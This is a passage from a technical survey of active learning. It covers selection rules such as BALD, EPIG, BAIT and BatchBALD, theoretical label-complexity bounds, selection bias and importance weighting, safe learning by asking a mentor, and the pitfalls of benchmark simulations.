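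When labels are noisy, there may be no model that fits all of them. Each model then predicts probabilities, and the rule has to separate disagreement from noise. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, did this with a rule called Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. The score of a candidate x is

H[y | x] − E_θ( H[y | x, θ] ),

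where θ stands for the parameters of one possible model and E_θ averages over the models that are plausible given the labels so far. The first term is the entropy of the models' average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of their separate predictions.

Suppose every plausible model gives a vague memo a 50 percent chance of being relevant. The entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy of the individual predictions are both 1 bit, so the score, which is the difference between them, is 0. For a Danish contract, half of the models predict 95 percent and the other half 5 percent. The average prediction is still 50 percent, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the contract scores 0.71 bits. Uncertainty sampling would rate the two documents equally because their average predictions are the same.

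BALD scores each candidate by how much information its label is expected to provide about the model's parameters, one of the quantities that MacKay proposed in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*. Calculating this directly requires updating the model for every possible label of every candidate and measuring the entropy of the resulting distribution over all the parameters. Houlsby and colleagues' version needs only predictions from a sample of plausible models, such as the trees of a random forest or repeated runs of one neural network with dropout, which switches off a different random set of units each time.

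### Information that no prediction needs

A label can provide a lot of information about a model's parameters without improving any prediction that matters. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme example of a Gaussian process whose predictions matter only for inputs between 0 and 1. The noise variance and the function's initial variance are both 1, so a label far from all the others provides ½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits. M labels at the inputs M, 2M, 3M and so on, up to M², provide about M/2 bits, which grows without limit as M increases.

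The initial covariance between the function's values at 1 and at M, the nearest labelled input, is exp(−(M − 1)²), which is already only about 0.0000001 when M is 5. So although the labels score very highly under BALD, they are useless for predictions between 0 and 1.

A larger pool makes this failure more likely because it contains more unusual examples. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that filtering these out beforehand is not a general solution, since an unusual example may share features with common ones, and its label may then be informative about them.

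The D-optimal designs of classical statistics have the same weakness. They use the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely a label at a given input would determine the parameters. In linear regression, this matrix is xxᵀ/σ² for an input vector x. The matrices for separate labels add, and a D-optimal design maximises the determinant of their sum.

In the two-group example, the summed matrix has the numbers of labels in A and B on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is the product of the two numbers. It starts at 4 × 1 = 4. A label in A would raise it to 5 and a label in B to 8, so the D-optimal choice is B. BALD also chooses B, with a score of 0.5 bits against 0.16 for A. In linear models with normal noise, BALD's score is ½ log₂ of the factor by which the determinant grows, so the two rules always choose the same query.

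In the long run, both rules give the groups equal numbers of labels, however rare B is. With 50 labels in each group, the average variance is 0.02. A random sample of 100 would typically have 95 labels in A and 5 in B, and its average variance would be 0.95/95 + 0.05/5, which is also 0.02, so the D-optimal design saves no labels in this example. The best split, about 81 labels in A and 19 in B, gives an average variance of 0.0144. Random sampling would need about 139 labels to match that.

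### Expected error across the pool

To find the best split, a rule has to take into account how common each kind of case is. Roy and McCallum did this by estimating the error that would remain across the whole pool after a query. The score of a candidate x is

Σ_y p(y | x) × (1/N) Σ_x′ H[y′ | x′, D + (x, y)],

and the system queries the candidate with the lowest score. D is the current training set, and x′ runs over the N cases in the pool. For each candidate, the system adds one possible label, retrains the model and averages the entropy of its predictions over the pool. It repeats this for every possible label and weights the results by how likely the current model considers each label. To estimate the share of wrong classifications instead, the system replaces the entropy with one minus the probability of the most likely class.

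A naive implementation takes an enormous amount of computation. With 9,800 unlabelled documents and two classes, choosing a single query would mean retraining the model 19,600 times and making about 192 million predictions. To reduce this, Roy and McCallum used a naive Bayes classifier, which learns from word counts and can add a document by updating only a few of them. They also suggested estimating the error on a few hundred documents rather than the whole pool, and considering only a random subset of candidates.

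The estimated error depends on the model's confidence, so a model that is confident and wrong appears to have little error left. Roy and McCallum acknowledged that their rule favours labels that strongly reinforce what the model already predicts. They considered this reasonable because the most useful labels usually agree with the model's predictions for most of the pool. Naive Bayes made the problem worse because its probabilities tend to be very close to 0 or 1. Roy and McCallum got more moderate probabilities by averaging several classifiers, each trained on a different resample of the labels.

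Fisher information can also take the pool into account. Ash, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Gone Fishing*, proposed a method called BAIT, which chooses the set of labelled cases S that minimises

tr( (Σ_S I(x))⁻¹ I_U ),

where I(x) is the Fisher information of a case, I_U is the total over the pool, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the two-group example, with I_U averaged over the pool, this is 0.95 divided by the number of labels in A plus 0.05 divided by the number in B. That is exactly the average variance, so BAIT chooses A. A determinant cannot make use of I_U in this way. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so I_U would only multiply every score by the same number.

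Ash and colleagues compared the determinant rule with BAIT on 100 separate kinds of input, where the i-th kind occurred with frequency proportional to 1/i². The determinant rule chose all 100 kinds in turn, while BAIT concentrated on the common ones and had a much lower expected error.

For a linear model with known noise, BAIT can choose every query in advance. But a neural network changes its internal representation of the cases as it learns, so BAIT recalculates the Fisher information after each round of labelling. It uses only the network's last layer, because the matrix for all the weights would be far too large. The theory behind BAIT assumes that some setting of the model's parameters describes the data correctly and that training can find the best setting. Ash and colleagues accept that these conditions do not hold for neural networks.

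### Expected predictive information gain

Bickford Smith and colleagues kept the information measure of BALD but applied it to predictions instead of parameters. Their rule, expected predictive information gain or EPIG, gives a candidate x the score

E_x*( H[y* | x*] − E_y H[y* | x*, x, y] ).

Here x* is a target drawn at random from the distribution of cases the model will be used on, and y* is its unknown label. The score is how much learning the candidate's label would reduce the entropy of the target's label, averaged over targets and the candidate's possible labels. The targets serve the same purpose as Cohn and colleagues' reference points.

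For classification, ranking candidates by EPIG is equivalent to ranking them by the log-loss error the model expects after the query. Roy and McCallum also estimated this error, but EPIG requires no retraining. The system takes a sample of plausible models and checks whether their predictions for the candidate and the target vary together. If the models that classify a Danish contract as relevant also tend to classify other Danish contracts as relevant, that contract's label is informative about the others. With K models and M targets, scoring each candidate takes work proportional to K × M, compared with K for BALD. A hundred targets can therefore require about a hundred times as much computation, though this may still cost little compared with the expert.

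*ALINE* (2025) gives a closed form of EPIG for normally distributed predictions:

E_x*( ½ log [ V(y) V(y*) / ( V(y) V(y*) − C² ) ] ),

where V(y) and V(y*) are the variances of the two labels, including noise, and C is the covariance between the two predictions. For two cases in group A, each variance is 1.25 and C is 0.25, so a label in A provides 0.029 bits about another case in A. For B, the variances are 2 and C is 1, which gives 0.21 bits. Multiplying by the groups' shares of the cases gives 0.028 bits for a label in A and 0.010 for a label in B.

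| What the rule measures | Label in A | Label in B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current variance | 0.25 | 1 | B |
| Information about parameters (BALD), in bits | 0.16 | 0.50 | B |
| Determinant after the query (D-optimal) | 5 | 8 | B |
| Fall in average variance (Cohn and colleagues; BAIT) | 0.0475 | 0.025 | A |
| Information about predictions (EPIG), in bits | 0.028 | 0.010 | A |

If errors in B cost ten times as much, the figures for B in the last two rows increase tenfold and all five rules choose B. The first three rules would have chosen B anyway, so they are right only by luck. EPIG switches to B when errors there cost 2.7 times as much as in A, and the variance rule switches at 1.9 times. For cost ratios between these two, the best query depends on whether the user wants to reduce squared error or log loss.

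Like reference points, EPIG's targets can often come from the pool. If the cases that matter are available but nobody is allowed to label them, for example because they are confidential, the system can use them as targets and choose its queries from other cases. A pool collected from the web may contain the right kinds of case in the wrong proportions. If the user knows the class proportions the model will face, the system can use its predictions to draw targets in roughly those proportions.

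*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) identifies another of MacKay's criteria, the mean marginal information gain, as a precedent for EPIG. MacKay averaged the gain over a fixed set of inputs and relied on a normal approximation, whereas EPIG averages over a distribution of inputs and works with any model if we can sample plausible versions of it. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) uses approximations based on Fisher information to connect EPIG with BAIT.

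Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Active Learning*, studied rules that aim at specified targets when the system can query only part of the input space. For example, a hospital might be able to test a drug only on adults but also want predictions for teenagers. Some uncertainty about teenagers may remain however many adults it tests. Hübotter and colleagues proved that, under general conditions, their rules eventually reduce the uncertainty about the targets to the lowest level that the accessible data allow. This result does not guarantee that the rules reach that level with few labels.

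### Recent versions of EPIG

It is hard to obtain a sample of plausible models for a large neural network. *When, Where, How* (2026) avoids needing one by using a tabular foundation model, a network trained in advance on many tables that predicts new labels from the labelled rows in its input. To find out how a candidate's label would change a prediction, the system adds the candidate to the input with each possible label in turn and gets the new predictions. This is close to Roy and McCallum's procedure, but the system extends the input instead of retraining the model, so the weights stay fixed. A candidate's score is zero only if none of its possible labels would change the prediction for any target.

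*Causal-EPIG* (2025) concerns how a treatment affects different kinds of people. Each query pairs a person with a treatment, and the user wants to know the difference between the outcomes with and without the treatment. Predicting each outcome well is useful only for estimating that difference. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses both BALD and EPIG to choose which tests to run on a robot, and the result of each test is the label.

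EPIG has a weakness when the model has hyperparameters that must also be learned, such as those that control how quickly a Gaussian process's predictions change from one input to the next. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes that EPIG for Gaussian processes doesn't consider what a query would reveal about these hyperparameters. If they are wrong, the variances in the formula are wrong too, and the queries chosen with them may do little to correct the mistake. Houlsby and colleagues had shown that BALD can either include hyperparameters among the things to learn about or exclude them, but the user has to decide which.

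### Choosing several queries at once

These rules are simplest to use one query at a time, but retraining a large network after every answer is slow and wastes the expert's time. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) gives the example of a medical specialist who labels a single scan, after which everybody waits for the model to retrain before another specialist can label the next one. Most systems therefore request labels in batches.

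The ten highest-scoring cases are often nearly identical, so if they are queried as a batch, one label might have been enough for all of them. Lewis and Gale queried four headlines at a time, two with probabilities just above 0.5 and two just below. Exact duplicates have the same probability, so they normally filled no more than half of a batch.

In the two-group example, every case in A has a higher variance-reduction score than any case in B, so the ten highest-scoring cases are all in A. Labeling those ten reduces the average variance from 0.2875 to 0.118. If the system instead recalculates the scores after each choice, which doesn't require any new labels here, it chooses eight cases from A and two from B, and the average variance falls to 0.096.

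Kirsch and colleagues' method, BatchBALD, makes the same correction to BALD. It scores a batch by the information that all of its labels together provide about the parameters:

H[y₁, …, y_b] − E_θ( H[y₁, …, y_b | θ] ).

Suppose the pool contains two copies of the Danish contract, and the lawyer might misjudge each copy independently. BALD gives each copy 0.71 bits, for a total of 1.43. BatchBALD gives the pair 0.88 bits, because the second copy adds only 0.17. A document that scores 0.3 bits on its own and provides unrelated information would be a better second choice. The system must use the same sampled models for every case in the batch when it calculates the joint entropy, since otherwise it cannot detect that the two labels would tend to agree.

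Searching through all possible batches would take far too long, so BatchBALD builds the batch one case at a time. Kirsch and colleagues proved that the resulting batch always has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the highest possible score. The joint entropy still takes a lot of computation, since ten cases with ten classes have 10¹⁰ combinations of labels. Kirsch and colleagues calculated it exactly for roughly the first four cases in a batch and estimated it from 10,000 random combinations after that. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) presents a faster approximation for large batches.

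Core-set selection, from Sener and Savarese's *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), aims only for diversity. It represents each case by the activity of the network's second-to-last layer, then repeatedly adds the case farthest from every case already labelled or chosen. It needs no estimate of uncertainty, but it may use labels on cases that the model already classifies correctly and with confidence. In the two-group example, it couldn't choose between A and B because both already have a label. It also depends on distances in the network's representation being meaningful. In the experiments of Ash, Zhang and colleagues, it often did worse than random sampling on complex data when the network was not convolutional (the type designed for images).

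Their own method, BADGE, combines uncertainty with diversity. It represents each case by a gradient, the direction and size of the change that a label would make to the weights of the network's last layer. Since the label is unknown, BADGE uses the class that the model considers most likely. Ash and colleagues proved that this gives the shortest gradient of any possible label, so its length is a cautious estimate of the case's influence. The part of the gradient for class i is

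(pᵢ − 1[i = ŷ]) × z,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of the class, 1[i = ŷ] is 1 for the most likely class and 0 for the others, and z is the output of the second-to-last layer. With two classes and the same z, a case predicted at 50 percent has a gradient 50 times as long as one predicted at 99 percent.

BADGE then draws cases at random, each with a probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch. Near copies of a chosen case have almost no chance of selection, and neither do most confident predictions, because their gradients are all close to zero and so close to each other. But the gradient depends on the predicted probability and not on the reason for it, so a vague memo and a Danish contract both predicted at 50 percent have equally long gradients. BADGE also works only for classification. BAIT handles numerical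 labels as well, and accounts for every possible class instead of only the most likely one. It builds each batch by adding twice as many cases as it needs and then removing half.

A diverse batch doesn't always reduce average variance the most. With ten queries in the two-group example, BatchBALD would take six or seven from B and three or four from A, leaving an average variance of about 0.13 or 0.14. That is much lower than the 0.242 left by taking the ten highest BALD scores, which all belong to B, but higher than the 0.118 left by taking all ten from A, a batch with no diversity.

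## What can be proved about the labels saved

Active learning saves the most labels when the only thing to learn is a single cut-off, like the date after which all of the lawyer's documents were relevant. Suppose the cases have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a case is positive if its value lies above an unknown cut-off, and the labels have no noise. Binary search halves the remaining range with each query, so after ten labels the range has length 1/1,024, and any cut-off inside it gives an error below 0.001.

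Random sampling needs on the order of 1,000 labels to do the same. A randomly chosen example helps only if it falls between the highest value labelled negative and the lowest value labelled positive, and this gap shrinks as labels accumulate. The system needs about 3,700 random labels for a 95 percent chance that every cut-off consistent with them has an error of at most 0.001.

An active learner can collect the same 3,700 cases without labels and work out all their labels with 12 queries. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) uses this argument to show that the number of queries grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the target error, while the number of labels needed with random sampling grows with 1/ε. If ε falls to 0.0001, the number of labels needed with random sampling rises from 3,700 to about 37,000, while the number of queries rises from 12 to 16.

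### Short intervals and rare events

Dasgupta's counterexample adds a second cut-off, so the positive cases lie between two unknown values. If the line is divided into 1,000 intervals that each contain 0.1 percent of the cases, and one interval contains all the positives, a query anywhere else gets the answer "negative" and rules out a single interval. After 500 queries, the system has an even chance of having found the right one. No selection rule can do better, because nothing distinguishes the remaining intervals until a query returns a positive label.

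Once the system has a positive case, it can find the ends of the interval with two binary searches. The total number of labels depends on how common positives are. If 20 percent of cases are positive, finding the first one by random querying takes five labels on average, and the binary searches take about 20 more to locate both ends with a total error of 0.001. If only 0.2 percent are positive, the binary searches still take about 20 labels, but finding the first positive takes 500 on average.

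Many of the events people most want to detect, such as fraud or a rare disease, are like the second case. Most of the labels are used to find a first positive example, and binary search saves none at that stage. Someone who already has a positive example, perhaps from a keyword search or a past incident, can skip that stage, as Lewis and Gale did in their main experiments. But with more than one input, rare events may form several separate clusters, and an example from one cluster may not help locate the others.

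Error is also a poor target for rare events. If fewer than 0.1 percent of cases are positive, a model that always predicts "negative" has an error below 0.1 percent without any labels, although it finds no positives. Confirming that the error is this low still takes on the order of 1,000 labels, even if there are no positives, because the system must check that it hasn't missed an interval of positives containing 0.1 percent of cases.

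### What makes a problem easy or hard

Straight-line classifiers show the same contrast. Suppose the inputs lie on a circle and a line separates the positives from the negatives. If the line can be anywhere, it may cut off a slice containing only 0.1 percent of the inputs. There are 1,000 such slices that don't overlap, so finding the right one is as hard as finding the short interval. If the line has to pass through the centre, half the inputs are always positive, and binary search works again.

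This good case extends to more dimensions. Dasgupta credits the strongest positive results of the time to the 1997 analysis of query by committee by Freund, Seung, Shamir and Tishby, and to later work on another algorithm. These results hold when the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions and the classifier passes through the centre and fits every label perfectly. To reach an error of ε, active learning then needs at most on the order of d log(d/ε) labels, and random sampling needs at least on the order of d/ε. With ten dimensions and a target error of 0.001, these expressions are about 92 and 10,000, though the constants that multiply them could differ.

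Dasgupta proposed a measure called the splitting index, ρ, to explain why some problems are so much easier than others. To reach an error of ε, the system must rule out at least one model from every pair that disagrees on more than a share ε of the inputs. A good query does this for a large fraction of the pairs whichever label the expert gives, and ρ is the fraction that the system can count on. It is 1/2 for a single cut-off and about ε for the short intervals.

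Every active learner needs at least 1/ρ labels for some targets, unless it has an enormous pool. Dasgupta also constructed a learner that needs about d/ρ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for a single cut-off and 2 for intervals. Dasgupta called this learner "hopelessly intractable", so the result shows how few labels could be enough but doesn't provide a practical method.

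Steve Hanneke's disagreement coefficient, θ, is easier to connect to a practical method. Let D(r) be the share of inputs on which at least two models disagree, counting only models that differ from the true one on at most a share r of inputs. Then

θ = the largest value of D(r)/r for any r above ε.

For a single cut-off, the models within r of the truth have cut-offs at most r to either side of the true one, so they disagree on a share 2r of the inputs and θ is 2. For an interval containing a share p of the cases, θ is the larger of 4 and 1/p. The 1/p arises because, once r exceeds p, a model can omit the true interval and put a tiny one anywhere on the line, so for every input there is some pair of models that disagree about it.

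Cohn, Atlas and Ladner's selective sampling queries only inputs on which the surviving models disagree, and the coefficient θ determines how well it works. Suppose all surviving models have an error of at most r. Halving r takes on the order of d/r random inputs with labels, but the label is already known wherever the models agree. The expert therefore has to label at most a share θr of these inputs, which is θr × d/r = θd labels. Reaching an error of ε takes about log(1/ε) halvings, or roughly θ × d × log(1/ε) labels in total. θ is 5 with 20 percent positives and 500 with 0.2 percent, in both cases the average number of random queries needed to find the first positive.

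Both measures depend on the distribution of the inputs and on the true model, which the user doesn't know in advance. The star number depends only on the set of models. It is the largest number of inputs for which the set contains one model and, for each input, another model that disagrees with the first on that input but agrees with it on the rest. For a single cut-off it is 2, because only the nearest input on each side of the cut-off can change its label alone. For intervals it has no limit.

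Hanneke and Yang proved the main result in 2015 for labels without noise, and *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) summarises it. If an infinite set of models has a finite star number, pool-based active learning needs on the order of log(1/ε) labels even in the worst case. If the star number is infinite, some combination of distribution and true model requires at least on the order of 1/ε labels. The star number is infinite for linear classifiers with two or more inputs and for neural networks that can represent them. Most models in practical use therefore have no general guarantee of exponential savings, although a particular data set may still allow them.

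### Larger pools and constructed queries

A system that can construct its own inputs may escape these limits. Wang and Dughmi note that for linear classifiers with two inputs, constructed queries reduce the worst case from order 1/ε labels to order log(1/ε). The system can ask about points between and beyond those in the pool to locate the boundary line. Constructed queries don't help with intervals, because the positives may still be anywhere.

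Rare inputs in a pool can also reduce the number of labels needed. In one of Dasgupta's examples, the classifier may cut only a tiny slice from the common inputs, but it always divides a second, rare kind in half. Binary search on the rare inputs locates the slice, which reduces the total to the order of log(1/ε) labels. If the rare kind makes up a share τ of inputs, the system must collect at least on the order of 1/τ unlabelled cases to find any.

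Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, worked out when this is possible for linear classifiers that pass through the origin. Only the direction of an input from the origin matters for these. The inputs must have zero probability of lying exactly on any given plane through the origin, and every range of directions, taken together with its opposite, must have some probability. Under those two conditions, a pool learner with n input dimensions and a failure probability of δ needs on the order of

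n log³n × log(n/(εδ))

labels, whatever the distribution looks like otherwise. Without either condition, there are distributions that require on the order of 1/ε labels even with unlimited unlabelled data.

Sharma's method may need a very large pool of unlabelled cases, which grows exponentially with n even when the directions are spread evenly. In three or more dimensions, no pool size chosen in advance is always safe, because for every size some distribution satisfies both conditions and still requires on the order of 1/ε labels. These theorems cover the number of labels and unlabelled cases, but not computing time.

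### Noisy labels

The results so far assume that one of the models fits every label. Researchers call the setting without this assumption agnostic. The best available model then has some error rate ν, perhaps because experts contradict themselves or because the true pattern isn't a straight line. In this setting, ε now means the extra error above ν that the user will accept.

Noise limits the savings because a system may need many labels to settle even one question. Suppose 60 percent of a large group of similar memos are relevant. The lawyer has to label about 65 of them to determine with 95 percent confidence whether most are relevant. If the figure is 51 percent, she has to label about 6,800. Choosing the memos carefully doesn't help, since each label is like another toss of the same coin. In general, detecting a difference of size ε takes on the order of 1/ε² labels.

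In 2006 Matti Kääriäinen used this kind of argument to show that active learning needs on the order of 1/ε² labels, as random sampling does, if the noise can take any form. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes two ways around this result. The first assumes that few inputs have label probabilities close to 50 percent, as in the Tsybakov noise conditions, under which active learning needs strictly fewer labels. The second lets the model abstain, with a penalty slightly smaller than that of a random guess. The lawyer's model could then put the 51 percent memos in an "undecided" pile instead of using 6,800 labels on them. For algorithms that can abstain in this way, the number of labels needed grows only as a power of log(1/ε).

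Other researchers looked for methods that are safe to use when the amount of noise is unknown. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni (2007), in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, extended selective sampling to noisy labels. They proved that their method never needs more labels than the usual bound for random sampling, and needs exponentially fewer for some models and distributions. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, point out that methods whose guarantees rely on the disagreement coefficient are inefficient on some inputs. They designed an algorithm that is competitive with the best possible one for the given problem.

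Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proved that the leading term in the optimal number of queries is always smaller than the number of labels random sampling needs, by a factor proportional to ν, the error rate of the best model in the set. This settled a question that had been open for about two decades. Earlier general bounds multiplied the leading term by the disagreement coefficient or a similar quantity, so they guaranteed a saving only in restricted cases. Hanneke removed this multiplier for every set of models.

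The leading term is on the order of dν/ε² for random sampling and dν²/ε² for active learning. If the lawyer's best possible model errs on 5 percent of documents, the active term is about a twentieth of the random-sampling term, apart from constants. Both terms grow with 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples the labels in each case. The theorem is therefore consistent with Kääriäinen's, and the saving is a constant factor for any fixed ν.

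A leading term also approximates the total number of labels only when ε is small enough. For intervals, d is 2. With ν at 0.05 and ε at 0.01, the expressions give 1,000 labels for random sampling and 50 for active learning. But finding a short interval takes on the order of 1/ε, or 100, labels even without noise, so the total can't be just 50. With ε at 0.001, the expressions give 100,000 and 5,000, and the 1,000 or so labels for finding the interval are a much smaller share of the total. The word "always" in the title thus refers to the leading term when no model is perfect, and active learning isn't guaranteed to save labels on every project with a small budget.

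### Selection bias in training

Training on chosen examples can also produce a worse model than training on random ones. Suppose a pool contains 950 cases of type A, all with label 0, and 50 cases of type B, all with label 1, and a model predicts the same number for every case. Trained on a random sample, it predicts about 0.05, the average label in the pool, and its mean squared error is about 0.0475. Trained on 50 cases of each type, it predicts 0.5, and its error is 0.25, more than five times as high.

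This distortion arises because the model is too simple to tell A from B. A model that could tell them apart would predict 0 for one and 1 for the other, however many labels of each type it had. The simple model has to predict the same number for both, and the mix of training cases determines that number. Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan assume that bias is negligible, which excludes this problem.

The usual correction weights each label by one divided by the probability that the system would query it. Suppose the system queries every B case and each A case with probability 1/19. It will get 50 labels from B and about 50 from A. Each B label gets a weight of 1, and each A label gets a weight of 19 because it represents itself and the 18 similar cases that the system skipped. The weighted average is 50/(50 × 19 + 50), which is 0.05 again.

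Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, built a learning method on this correction because many earlier methods had trouble when no model in the set separated the data perfectly. For each input, the system computes a probability p and asks the expert for a label with that probability. It trains on the sum of the losses on the labelled inputs, each divided by its p. An input with loss ℓ contributes ℓ/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is p × ℓ/p = ℓ, the same as if the expert labelled everything.

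*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that the correction is exact because the system sets the selection probabilities, so the bias in its sample is known. The correction requires random selection. A rule that always queries the highest-scoring case gives every other case a probability of zero at that step, and weighting cannot correct for a type of case that the rule never selects. Uncertainty sampling in its usual form therefore needs added randomness before this correction can work.

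Removing the bias increases the variance. The contribution of a case with loss ℓ and labelling probability p has variance ℓ²(1/p − 1), which is 18ℓ² when p is 1/19 and 99ℓ² when p is 1/100. One mistaken label with a weight of 100 can outweigh dozens of correct ones. Beygelzimer and colleagues had to keep the probabilities from becoming too small in order to prove a bound on the number of labels.

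Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, adapted the weights to a pool from which the system draws cases without putting them back. In a pool of N cases with a budget of M labels, the m-th query gets the weight

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

where q is the probability with which the system chose that case from those still unlabelled. If every remaining case was equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. If the budget covers the whole pool, every weight is also 1, because there is no selection left to correct. With 1,000 cases and 100 labels, a first query that was four times as likely as average gets a weight of 0.32.

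Removing the bias helped Farquhar and colleagues' simple models, such as linear regression, but it could hurt large neural networks trained on few labels. A flexible network fits its training examples too closely, so its training loss is lower than its loss on new cases. Active learning tends to pick difficult cases, which raises the training loss. These two biases partly cancel, so correcting only the one from active learning leaves nothing to offset the one from overfitting. Weights may also have little influence on a network that can fit every label exactly, since its loss is then zero under any weights. The case for correction is therefore strongest for simple models that are clearly wrong, and weak for many of the networks now in use.

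### Asking for help when a mistake cannot be undone

All of these results concern only the final model, so wrong predictions during training don't count against the learner. But a surgical robot or a self-driving car has to act while it is still learning, and some of its errors are permanent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when such a system should ask an expert, whom they call a mentor.

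Plaut and colleagues studied a system that faces T inputs one after another. For each, it either acts by itself or asks a mentor, who shows the right action. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through all T steps safely. The system never observes these probabilities, so it learns only by asking. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. Plaut and colleagues wanted both the regret and the fraction of inputs the system asks about to approach zero as T grows.

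The first result is that no system can guarantee safety in general if its share of queries approaches zero. In some problems, the mentor is perfectly safe but the system's regret approaches 1. The proof divides the inputs into many sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help in the others. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, at least 9,000 sections never receive a query, and the system guesses wrong about half the time in those sections. In the proof's construction, each wrong guess can carry an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but about 450,000 wrong guesses leave a chance of about 1 in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

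The positive theorem makes two main assumptions to rule out such problems. The first is that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn, for example one with a finite VC dimension when the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. The second, local generalisation, is that using the mentor's action from a similar input x′ changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe at x by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L.

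Under these assumptions, a fairly simple algorithm works. It keeps a weighted vote over the possible policies and updates the weights with occasional random queries. Before acting, it measures the distance from the current input to the nearest one for which the mentor chose the same action, and it queries the mentor if that distance is too large. The random queries keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the loss from each one. With n input dimensions and ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is at most on the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries at most on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

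*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to systems whose actions affect which situations they face next, and which can't be reset after an error. The system must earn a high reward as well as avoid danger. The paper proves that over T steps, the number of queries and the total reward lost compared with the mentor are both at most on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so both approach zero per step. However, the system is only guaranteed to do about as well as its mentor, who may be far from perfect.

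The guaranteed saving grows very slowly when inputs have many dimensions. Leaving out constants, the 2025 bound for a million steps allows about 32,000 queries with one dimension, 530,000 with ten and 930,000 with a hundred. The bound falls to one query per 100 steps after 10⁸ steps with one dimension and 10⁴⁴ with ten. These are worst-case guarantees, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting from existing data would considerably reduce the number of queries. Their algorithm also assumes that the system can measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which amounts to always recognising an unfamiliar one. They call this a major open problem and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

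## Simulations on data sets with known labels

Most of the evidence about how active learning performs on ordinary data comes from simulations that use data sets with existing labels. Worst-case theorems give little information about this performance.

### The hidden-label test

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, ran a typical simulation on 10,000 statements labelled as subjective or objective. They set aside 2,000 for testing and hid the labels of the other 8,000, which formed the pool. Each model started with the labels of 200 randomly chosen statements, and the selection rule then chose more statements in batches. After each batch, they retrained the model and measured its accuracy on the test statements. They ran the simulation ten times from different starting labels, and did the same with random sampling in place of the selection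 rule.

A convolutional network trained on 800 labels classified 86.3 percent of the test statements correctly when uncertainty sampling chose which statements to label, and 85.3 percent when the choice was random. With 1,600 labels, random sampling reached 87.9 percent. Linear interpolation suggests that it needed about 1,100 labels to reach 86.3 percent, so active learning saved about 300 labels, or more than a quarter. The saving is hard to measure when the learning curve is this flat, because a small error in either accuracy changes the estimate a lot.

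Besides leaving out real annotators, the test makes it easy to overlook the labels needed for tuning. A network's accuracy depends on settings such as the learning rate, which researchers adjust using extra labelled examples. Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, describe a "validation paradox" in which a user who wants to find the best rule for a new data set would have to label a separate set of examples for each rule, which defeats the purpose of active learning. Even checking a single rule is difficult. Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime*, examined existing ways to estimate a model's accuracy during labelling and found none reliable.

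Benchmark pools are also unusually tidy. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that many of these studies use, has exactly 6,000 pictures in each of its ten classes. A company's files are more likely to contain blank scans, duplicates and documents that fit no class.

*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports that published results for the random-sampling baseline differ by as much as 13 percent between studies that use the same data set and settings. A new rule that beats a baseline copied from another paper by two or three points may therefore be no better than random sampling. The review recommends comparing every rule with repeated random runs in the same experiment.

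### Simple models and tabular data

*Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 earlier comparisons, many of which contradict each other. One of the first, by Schein and Ungar in 2007, tested seven ways of choosing which examples to label for logistic regression on 10 data sets, with 100 combinations of starting labels and test examples for each. A variance rule from optimal experimental design was the most likely to match or beat random sampling, but it was slow to compute. Uncertainty sampling and query by committee gave mixed results.

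Uncertainty sampling did better in later comparisons. In *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression*, Yang and Loog (2016) used 44 real data sets and three artificial ones, and found that uncertainty sampling did exceptionally well overall. But on many data sets, no single rule did much better than random sampling.

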